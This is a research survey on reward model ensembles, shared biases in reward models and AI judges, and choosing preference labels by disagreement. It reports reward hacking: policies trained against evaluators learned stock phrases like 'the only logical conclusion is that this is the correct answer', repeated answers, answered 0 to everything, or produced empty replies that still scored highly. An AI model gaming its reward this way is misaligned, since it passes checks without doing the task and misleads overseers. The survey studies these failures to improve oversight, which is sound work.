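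The larger reward model was trained on the same human labels as the small ones, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels. PaLM 2 also favored the ensembles, but its judgments showed more cases in which quality fell as reinforcement learning continued.

### Errors that every member approved

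Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the outputs that all five members of an ensemble rewarded. They found five.

In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the replies labellers preferred and those they rejected. After reinforcement learning, about 50% of the assistant's replies were lists, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when any of three individual members did.

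The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Here the summaries preferred in the labels were already a little longer and copied a little more than the rejected ones, but training amplified these differences far beyond anything in the data.

In the factuality task, summaries became shorter and lost their numerals. A summary that leaves out the date and the number of victims contains fewer claims that could be wrong. All the reward models gave such summaries higher scores, and ensembles helped little on this task, regardless of which seed varied.

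Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs in the training data but underestimate it far from that boundary. Reinforcement learning moves the outputs far from it, where every reward model in the ensemble can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

In an invented example, the quality of a summary rises by 0.1 points per word up to 40 words and then falls at the same rate. The training data contain only summaries of 20 to 40 words. Three reward models all give a 40-word summary 4 points but have learned slightly different slopes of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 points per word.

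| Length | Scores | Range of scores | True quality | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| 80 words | 7.6, 8.0, 8.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 |

The range grows, but a flag that requires a range of one point would miss this eight-point error. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch this summary, but it would not help if the three models had learned the same slope.

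### A more optimistic experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles largely solve overoptimization, another name for reward hacking.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model chose between pairs of outputs, and they trained five much smaller reward models on its choices. They also used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

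They compared plain averaging with two cautious rules. One takes the lowest of the five scores, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, so that disagreement lowers the reward. With either cautious rule, they saw no overoptimization even when picking the best of 12,500 outputs. Plain averaging did overoptimize with the noisy labels. All three rules improved final quality over single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty of β = 0.01 to avoid overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered quality considerably.

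The choice of seeds can't explain why these results are better. The five reward models shared one pretrained model and differed only in their random final layer and the order of the training data. Ensembles of this kind were the weaker ones in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

The labels are a more likely explanation. Human labellers can share a systematic preference, such as the one for copied sentences, but randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular feature. The gold model may well have its own biases, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth, so if it overrates long answers and the five small models copy this, their scores count as correct. The experiment therefore measures only the errors the small models make in imitating the larger gold model, and many of those vary with the seed.

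*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared ensembles of four reward models with a single model that merges several specialized components, and the merged model generally did better. Here too, the gold model had learned from the same preference data as the models it was checking. It could show overoptimization, but it was poorly suited to detecting errors that came from that data.

### What a search for high scores finds

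Best-of-n selects for error as well as quality, and the more candidates it searches, the larger the error it can find. Afrin and Shihab calculated a limit on this effect. Suppose an ensemble picks the highest mean score among K candidates. Let v be the variance of the mean score's error, Var(c) + Var(u)/J for shared error c and individual errors u. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, and leaving aside any leniency that applies equally to every answer to a prompt,

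expected overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v × ln K)

The winner's error can't be larger than the largest of the K errors, so a bound on the largest error proves the result. For any positive number t, e^(t × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(t × error) over all K candidates. Each term in the sum averages at most e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (ln K)/t + tv/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln K / v), where it equals √(2v × ln K).

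Here is the limit for two kinds of panel. Each evaluator has an error variance of 1, of which 0.8 is shared in one kind and 0.2 in the other.

| | v | K = 4 | K = 32 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error, 4 evaluators | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Mostly shared error, unlimited evaluators | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Mostly individual error, 4 evaluators | 0.40 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
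| Mostly individual error, unlimited evaluators | 0.20 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Adding unlimited evaluators lowers the limit on overstatement by only 3% when most of the error is shared, compared with 29% when most of it is individual. The actual overstatement is usually well below the limit, because part of a winner's high score often reflects real quality. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, it never exceeded 56% of the limit.

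The search's effect on disagreement depends on which score it maximizes. If it maximizes one reward model's score, it tends to find outputs that this model overrates but the others don't, so disagreement grows. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this in reinforcement learning. As training went on, the reward models agreed less on how to rank the outputs, especially if the models came from different pretraining runs. Experts could find many of these errors by reading the outputs on which the models disagreed.

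If the search maximizes the ensemble's mean score, it favors outputs with high shared error and high average individual error. If the errors follow a bell curve, neither affects the spread of the scores, so the selected outputs would have much larger errors than ordinary candidates but no more disagreement. A team that picks outputs by an ensemble's mean score would then get no warning from the same ensemble's spread.

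Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They formed all 31 possible panels from five evaluators. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems, and about 3% of the answers were correct.

On the 120 problems reserved for the final test, picking answers by the mean score of all five evaluators gave a correct answer 10% of the time. A perfect selector would have been right 37% of the time, since the other problems had no correct answer to pick. Compared with the average single evaluator, using all five reduced score overstatement by 0.107 points and raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval, 0.3 to 5.8).

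No other way of combining the scores did measurably better than the plain mean. Afrin and Shihab tried the lowest score, a penalty for disagreement, weights based on the evaluators' estimated error covariances, and the factor method *CARE*. Each came within one correct answer of the mean on the 120 problems. The test is too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points, but the differences it found are much smaller than the improvement Coste and colleagues got from their cautious rules.

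### Training against several evaluators at once

Reinforcement learning searches much harder than best-of-32. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K without showing it the answers. An evaluator read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it assigned to "Yes".

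At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90% with the model itself as evaluator. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and some repeated the final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes.

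They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained, a Llama model, a SmolLM model and a Mistral model. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. The model had again learned to use stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Averaging the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities is already a fairly cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. One very low probability therefore reduces the reward sharply, which gave the model a strong incentive to find wrong solutions that no evaluator scored very low.

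Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped more than adding evaluators did. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the true answer on 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They used small models on a task with exact answers, so these percentages may not apply to essays or medical advice.

Rewarding agreement directly can fail even faster. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a model on science questions by sampling several answers to each and rewarding those that matched the majority. The model ended up answering 0 to unrelated questions, sometimes after reaching the correct result in its reasoning. Because all its answers to a question matched, each received the full reward.

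### Where a biased ensemble leads

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward model in an ensemble as a random draw from all the models that a training procedure could produce. Let r̄ be the average score over all those possible models. The paper proves that as the number of ensemble members n grows, a language model trained on the ensemble's mean score approaches the true quality of one trained on r̄, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

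If r̄ equals true quality, a large ensemble becomes as good as a perfect reward model. But if the training procedure has a bias, r̄ contains it, and a larger ensemble brings the language model closer to the behavior the bias favors.

Their formulas also show that even a small bias can matter. With a penalty of strength β, optimal training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β). If all the reward models give lists an undeserved bonus of b points, that bonus multiplies the odds of a list by e^(b/β).

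Suppose a model uses lists in 8% of its replies, and lists are no better or worse than prose. To reach 50%, the odds of a list have to grow by a factor of 11.5, which requires a reward bonus of b = 2.44β. Eisenstein and colleagues used β = 0.05 in the run where lists took over, so a bonus of 0.12 points is enough. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.12 points means a 53% chance of being preferred. A bias that small would hardly affect a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, but it could make half of all replies lists. The calculation assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and real training often stops well short of it.

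### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several biases. Four were at or near the top of a leading benchmark, and three of those came from one developer, Skywork. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

All five reward models penalized answers that expressed doubt. They tended to score a wrong answer lower when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" than when the same answer appeared without that phrase. When a correct answer began this way, their accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

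The five reward models also favored agreement with the user. For each model, Fein and colleagues selected questions it got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. If these rates held on a common set of questions, the share that all five models got wrong could be anywhere from 0% to 24%.

Reward models have traditionally preferred long answers, and the DeBERTa model did too. Several of the newer models preferred short ones, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the old bias. These models sometimes ranked a concise wrong solution above a correct one of nearly 500 words. If an ensemble included the old model, its members would often disagree about long answers, which would then go to experts. Without the old model, the ensemble could agree on the wrong answer.

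Developers are still working on these problems. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for undeserved preferences involving length, formatting, emoji, hedging and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Preference data as a cause

Reward models from different developers often learn from the same public datasets of human preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models built on Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, all trained on Skywork's preference data. They rewrote answers to add one feature at a time, such as jargon or vagueness, and kept the rest of the content as constant as they could. Three people compared each pair, and their majority choice served as the standard.

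On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Their preference for lists was less of an error, since people mostly liked the structured versions too. Across five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

Part of the cause is in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of Skywork's comparisons, looking at those where only one answer had a given feature. Labellers had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The preference for jargon was slight, so the reward models seem to have exaggerated a weak pattern.

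Bharadwaj and colleagues found support for this explanation when they added comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses, then trained the reward models further. The models contradicted people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%, and the average gap between the models' preference for these features and people's preference fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the contradictions remained, so either the added data were not enough or the bias has other causes.

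Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models gave systematically higher or lower scores to text that resembled the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Shared data may also explain this bias, since the public preference collections contain many outputs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and reward models may learn to recognize their styles.

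Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a language model against a current Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but on open-ended trivia questions they also became more confident and less accurate, which did not happen without the length penalty. Since all five reward models in the other study favored confident answers, an ensemble of them might well have rewarded the change.

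### Pretraining as a cause

Reward models also inherit preferences from the language model they start from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any preference training.

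To rule out other causes, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

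These preferences aren't necessarily errors, since nobody can say whether love or freedom is the right answer, but they show which differences an ensemble can expose. Five reward models built on Llama would tend to share Llama's leanings. Replacing two of them with Gemma models would produce disagreement in some of the cases where those shared leanings had made all five agree. It would do less to expose biases that come from the preference data. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested included both Llama and Gemma models, and on average they still preferred jargon and vague answers that people did not.

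## Do reward models learn more from comparisons chosen by disagreement than from random ones?

Some of the errors that reward models share come from their training labels, so more and better labels could correct them, but labels are slow to collect. Gleave and Irving estimated that at five minutes per comparison, 100,000 comparisons take over four years of full-time work. Query by committee is meant to save some of that time by asking people only about the comparisons on which an ensemble disagrees. Gleave and Irving tried it on reward models built from language models, which as far as they knew nobody had done before, and found that it worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. Some later experiments have found an advantage over random choice, and others have not.

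### Four ways to choose 4,096 comparisons

Gleave and Irving started from comparisons that people had already made between summaries of Reddit posts, in a collection known as TL;DR. They hid the labels of 92,858 of them. Their program drew 16 comparisons at random, chose one, revealed its label and trained on it, and went on until it had 4,096 labels. They tried four rules for choosing:

- *Random* takes any of the 16.
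- *Least confident* takes the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- *Thompson sampling* picks one ensemble member at random and takes the comparison to which that member gives the highest reward.
- *Highest variance* takes the comparison on which the members' probabilities differ most.

The ensemble's members were all copies of one language model with 417 million parameters. After training, Gleave and Irving measured how often the reward model predicted human choices on separate test comparisons. Over five runs, no rule for selecting training comparisons significantly beat random selection. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training.

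The experiment left little room for a gain. With the whole training set, a model of this size agreed with people only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gleave and Irving also point out that their program could only choose among existing pairs of summaries. Writing new pairs might have produced more informative comparisons.

### How closely variance tracked error

The variance rule could have failed because variance is a poor guide to error, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the first explanation, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with an *oracle*, a reward model trained on the full set of human labels. If the oracle gave one summary a 70% chance of winning, their program labelled that summary the winner with 70% probability. They trained an ensemble on some of these labels. They knew the oracle's exact probability for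 every comparison, so they could calculate how far the ensemble's prediction was from it.

The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and this error was 0.25 with 3 members and rose to 0.36 with 42, the highest value they found. At that level, variance explains about 13% of the differences in error.

If variance and error follow a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of 0.36, a rough calculation shows that the highest-variance comparison out of 16 has a larger error than about 68% of all comparisons, on average. Always picking the comparison with the largest error would give 94%, and picking at random would give 50%. Choosing by variance therefore tended to select comparisons with larger errors, but not reliably, and the difference wasn't enough to make the labels more useful for training.

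This test treats the oracle's labels as correct even when they are wrong, as Coste and colleagues did with their gold model. The correlation of 0.36 therefore covers only errors in imitating the oracle.

### Noisy labels and similar members

Gleave and Irving offer one explanation for each kind of rule. They think the least confident rule wastes labels on comparisons that people can't agree on. Suppose readers split evenly over two summaries and every ensemble member correctly predicts 50%. The rule picks this comparison first, although its label will be random. It passes over another comparison on which the members' predictions range from 55% to 95%, because their average of 75% looks more confident. Yet that label would show which members are closer to the truth. In the TL;DR data, the amount of human disagreement differed greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to hide what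 the model had yet to learn. A single judge's low confidence can likewise reflect either human disagreement or something the judge hasn't learned.

This doesn't explain why the variance rule failed, since variance is zero when all members predict 50%. Gleave and Irving suspect it failed because the members share a pretrained model. They didn't test this, but Eisenstein and colleagues' later results on pretraining seeds fit it. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, but if Gleave and Irving are right, staying close also makes the members alike. Training each member on a different half of the data didn't significantly change the correlation. Adding members helped, and Gleave and Irving speculated that thousands might be enough.

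### Control tasks, with simulated and human labels

Christiano and colleagues had better results with simulated robots and Atari games, where choosing queries by disagreement helped in about three quarters of the tasks, by Gleave and Irving's count. Christiano and colleagues trained their reward models from scratch, so the ensemble members did not share a pretrained model.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) ran a similar experiment on 12 control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen with a robot hand and navigating a maze. They compared five methods of estimating a small reward model's uncertainty. Each method started with 8 labelled comparisons and then added 60 from a pool of 150,000. A program labelled the comparisons using the task's true reward, and roughly 5% to 15% of the labels were wrong.

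Instead of variance, their main rule used *information gain*, which is the epistemic part of an ensemble's total uncertainty:

information gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

An invented example with two members shows how this can differ from variance.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison A | 40% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.03 bits |
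| Comparison B | 79% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.09 bits |

On comparison A, both members give each output close to a 50% chance of winning, so either result would be weak evidence about which member is right. On B, member 1 gives the less likely output a 21% chance of winning and member 2 gives it 1%, so a win for that output would be strong evidence for member 1.

Three of the five methods learned significantly faster from comparisons chosen by this rule than from random ones. An ordinary ensemble of five networks gained the most. Zhou and Biyik's method, which tracks uncertainty in a 200-dimensional slice of the network's parameters, did not gain significantly. When they selected by disagreement instead, neither their method nor its strongest competitor did better than with random comparisons.

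The learning method also mattered. Selecting comparisons raised the ensemble's score on Zhou and Biyik's measure of learning speed by 0.12. Their own method, learning from random comparisons, still scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with selection.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated labels with labels from crowd workers. On the same 12 tasks, none of the five methods learned faster from chosen comparisons than from random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect this is because the workers' preferences differed from one another, while their method assumes a single annotator. All five methods also fitted these labels poorly, so choosing the comparisons may have had little room to help.

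### A gain with human labels

Choosing comparisons selectively can still help when the labels come from humans. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, used Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between assistant replies. They left a small Gemma language model unchanged and trained only a final layer, which predicts the difference in score between two replies from Gemma's internal representations of them. For a model this simple, a formula gives a confidence interval around each predicted difference without an ensemble.

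Zhao and Jun argue that a wide interval is not a good enough reason to ask for a label. Suppose a reward model predicts a difference of 3 ± 2 for one pair of replies and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The interval is wider for the first pair, but it runs from 1 to 5, so the winner is already clear. The second runs from −0.8 to 1.2, so either reply could be better. They therefore choose the comparison with the highest value of

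half the interval's width − size of the predicted difference

This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the second.

They also prove that their rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose there are d unrelated comparisons, all with a clear winner except one, where the true difference is a small ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on the intervals' width needs about d/ε² labels to settle every winner, while theirs needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

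On the Anthropic data, the gain was much smaller but consistent. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by the paper's rule predicted held-out human choices better than those trained on comparisons chosen at random or by four other methods. They were also better at picking the best of eight replies, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of these differences were within the margin of error.

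The intervals measure uncertainty only in the final layer. If Gemma's internal description leaves out something that matters to people, such as whether a quotation is genuine, the intervals can be narrow and wrong.

### Wide gaps instead of close calls

All these rules select comparisons whose outcome is in doubt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that comparisons with a more predictable outcome can work better. They had 30 language models answer about 60,000 prompts. For each answer, an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model predicted a score and its uncertainty. A selection rule then chose two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge decided which was better.

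They used the resulting comparisons to train a reward model, which they tested on a benchmark. They also used them to train a language model by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the model towards preferred answers without a separate reward model. The figures below are gains over the untrained starting model, in percentage points.

| Rule for choosing two answers | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
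|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Widest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise any difference below 0.8 points for language models or 2 points for reward models. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for the language model and no better for the reward model.

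The rule that selects pairs with the widest plausible gap compares an optimistic estimate for one answer with a pessimistic estimate for the other. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by rules of this kind gave a better language model than training on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on a full set chosen without the ensemble.

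That rule does use uncertainty, since an uncertain score makes a wide gap more plausible. But taking the judge's best and worst answers did almost as well without any uncertainty estimate, so most of the benefit seems to come from the gap itself. The ensemble helped by finding wide gaps without having the judge score all 30 answers. Comparisons with wide gaps often have an obvious winner, so many would never trigger a disagreement flag.

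### Checking steps in mathematics

Choosing training data by disagreement has succeeded most clearly on a task with right and wrong answers. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution to find where the reasoning goes wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, built one from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with many separate final layers. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, supplied the labels.

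They sent a solution for labelling if the final layers' average prediction was less than 95% confident at any step, or if the layers' predictions had a standard deviation above 0.005. They checked only the steps up to the first predicted mistake, because it is hard to judge whether a step is correct after an earlier mistake.

Duan and colleagues trained a process reward model on half of 100,000 solutions, chosen for labelling by both disagreement and low confidence. It scored 0.673 on a benchmark of locating errors, as high as when all the solutions were labelled and 3.3 points higher than when the same number were chosen at random. Choosing by disagreement or low confidence alone worked less well. Performance improved as the researchers added final layers, up to about 32.

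They then applied the method to more than a million solutions and compared 256,000 that it selected with 256,000 chosen at random. The selected solutions again led to better performance. The training loss on them was also higher, which suggests they were harder.

All the final layers shared one pretrained model, the arrangement that Gleave and Irving blamed for their failure. The type of label may explain the difference. A step in a proof is usually either right or wrong, so low confidence mostly reflects something the model hasn't learned, whereas two readers can reasonably prefer different summaries.

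### When the model being trained writes the candidates

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of selecting comparisons in online DPO, where the language model keeps generating new answers as it trains and an evaluator labels them. The active method first selected the prompts on which the language model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. This tests whether uncertainty is useful for selecting comparisons, but the measure of uncertainty isn't ensemble disagreement.

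Choosing comparisons by disagreement, called active selection, rarely worked better than choosing them at random. When GPT-5 labelled the answers for a 7-billion-parameter model, the model trained with random selection won 54.7% of comparisons against its starting version, while the one trained with active selection won 49.0%. When the smaller GPT-5-mini did the labelling, random selection led 85.1% to 66.4% on a test of harmlessness for one model. Active selection also took about 181 seconds per training cycle, compared with 9 for random selection.

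Oh and colleagues' explanation is that answers from the current model are already informative, so a random sample provides variety with almost no extra effort. They tested one active method on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently.

They also show that the win rates can be misleading, because the evaluator that supplied the labels also measured the outcome. In one run, a small Gemma model trained on labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety. Its replies were about 206 characters long at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled replies were empty. Beaver still scored them higher than the original model's replies more than 70% of the time.

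Active selection seemed to protect against such collapses in some settings. On harmlessness, the small Gemma model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks after training on random pairs labelled by Beaver, and nothing after training on selected pairs. But each average covers only three runs, which varied widely. On instruction following, however, when the older DeBERTa reward model labelled the pairs, a Llama model lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

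### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Labels from | Pretrained network | Outcome measured by | Better than random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | Fine-tuned | Human choices | No |
| Zhou and Biyik, simulated labels | A program | None | Held-out comparisons | Three of five methods |
| Zhou and Biyik, human labels | Crowd workers | None | Held-out comparisons | No |
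| Zhao and Jun | People | Frozen | Human choices, reward models | Yes |
| Melikidze and colleagues, uncertainty only | AI judge | Frozen | Benchmarks | No |
| Duan and colleagues | AI reasoning model | Fine-tuned | Benchmark | Yes |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models, AI judges | Fine-tuned | Mostly the labelling evaluator | Rarely |

No single column explains the results. The two halves of Zhou and Biyik's experiment suggest that human labels make a gain harder to get, but Zhao and Jun got one with human labels. Both successful and unsuccessful experiments used a shared pretrained network, so sharing one isn't enough on its own to make selection useless. It may still be why variance was such a weak guide to error in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

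The pool of candidates probably matters more than the table suggests. In the larger experiment by Duan and colleagues, the process reward model was already confident about 47% of the solutions, and skipping those saved labels and did little harm. Oh and colleagues drew every candidate from the model in training and found a random pair about as useful as a selected one. A plausible reading is that selection helps when much of the pool would teach the reward model nothing new, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of the pool.

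### Why faster learning doesn't show that shared errors were found

A reward model can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels without losing any of its shared errors. Suppose an ensemble is wrong on 200 of 1,000 comparisons. Its members disagree on 120 of these and agree on the other 80. A team retrains it once with labels chosen by disagreement and once with the same number of random labels:

| | Before | Labels chosen by disagreement | Random labels |
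|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on disputed comparisons | 120 | 40 | 70 |
| Errors on agreed comparisons | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 88% | 87% |

Choosing comparisons by disagreement gives slightly higher accuracy than choosing them at random, but it removes none of the 80 errors on which the models agree, while random choice removes 20. Reporting only accuracy would favor disagreement and hide this difference.

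The results of Duan and colleagues leave this possibility open. Their selective method matched the score from labelling everything (0.673) sooner, but its best score was only slightly higher, at 0.680. In the larger experiment, they left 498,733 solutions unlabelled because the final layers gave confident, nearly unanimous verdicts. Some of those verdicts may have been wrong, and the method gave no reason to check them. The labels from QwQ-32B also contained errors, since that model scored only 0.816 on the same benchmark. Where it made the same mistake as the process reward model, its label would have reinforced the mistake.

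Labels on disputed comparisons could still correct shared errors indirectly. If every member overrates long answers, a label against a disputed long answer may reduce the reward for length even on comparisons where the members agree. To test this, researchers would have to label a random sample of those agreed comparisons and count the errors before and after retraining on the disputed ones.

A disagreement flag that doesn't help choose training data might still help experts who only want to correct wrong scores. In Gleave and Irving's oracle test, higher variance went with larger errors, even though selecting training data by variance had not improved the model.

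## Do judges from different companies fail on the same items?

Judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine of them together carried about as much information as two independent judges. Disagreement was still a useful flag, since the majority verdict was wrong about four times as often when the judges disagreed as when they were unanimous. But about one in eleven unanimous verdicts was also wrong. Other studies have found similar overlaps in exam questions, law and rubric grading. More varied panels and better ways of combining votes have so far recovered only a small part of the loss caused by this overlap.

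### Nine judges and 100 people

Kohli's panel had two judges each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets. MNLI and SNLI use this task, while in AlphaNLI the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. One hundred people had labelled each of these items, and their most common answer counted as correct. A fourth test used 1,000 pairs of outputs from RewardBench, in which the judge had to pick the better output.

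| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

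The last row comes from a simulation in which the judges made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates as the real ones, but independently of each other. Kohli got these rates by measuring how often each real judge confused one label with another, separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. On MNLI, the simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real judges' vote.

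Hard items could produce correlated errors even if the judges had nothing else in common. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which reduced the mean correlation on MNLI from 0.391 to 0.060. When the simulation used ten levels of difficulty instead of three, difficulty explained 13% to 34% of the shortfall, depending on the dataset.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the judges' answers more random (temperature 0.5 instead of 0) made little difference either, leaving the panel with 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step gave slightly worse results, with 1.94 effective votes and an accuracy of 69.2%.

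People's errors overlapped less than the AI judges' did. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, although Kohli drew these labels from the pooled answers and did not track individual people across items.

### When unanimous verdicts were wrong

Kohli reports the MNLI results separately for each way the nine votes could split:

| Votes | Items | Leading verdict wrong |
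|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 21% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 37% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 35% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 53% |
| Split over all three labels | 111 | 46% |

Overall, 36.9% of the disputed verdicts were wrong, compared with 9.1% of the unanimous ones. Even verdicts with a single dissenting vote were wrong more than twice as often as unanimous ones. But if the judges had erred independently, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

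The majority was wrong on 280 items, and on 29 of these the judges were unanimous. Experts who read every disputed item would have seen the other 251 errors, but they would have had to read 68% of all items.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. On 22 of the 51, the judges split between two wrong labels, so a disagreement flag would have sent those items to an expert. On the other 29, they all gave the same wrong label. About half of the 51 were items that the panel labeled a contradiction and most people didn't.

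Some of these errors are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most, and an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. An expert might well have sided with the judges. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole overlap, because even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

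### How often two wrong models give the same answer

If a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, and that disagreement would alert an expert. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

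On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time. Picking wrong options at random would give 33%. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they chose the same one 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

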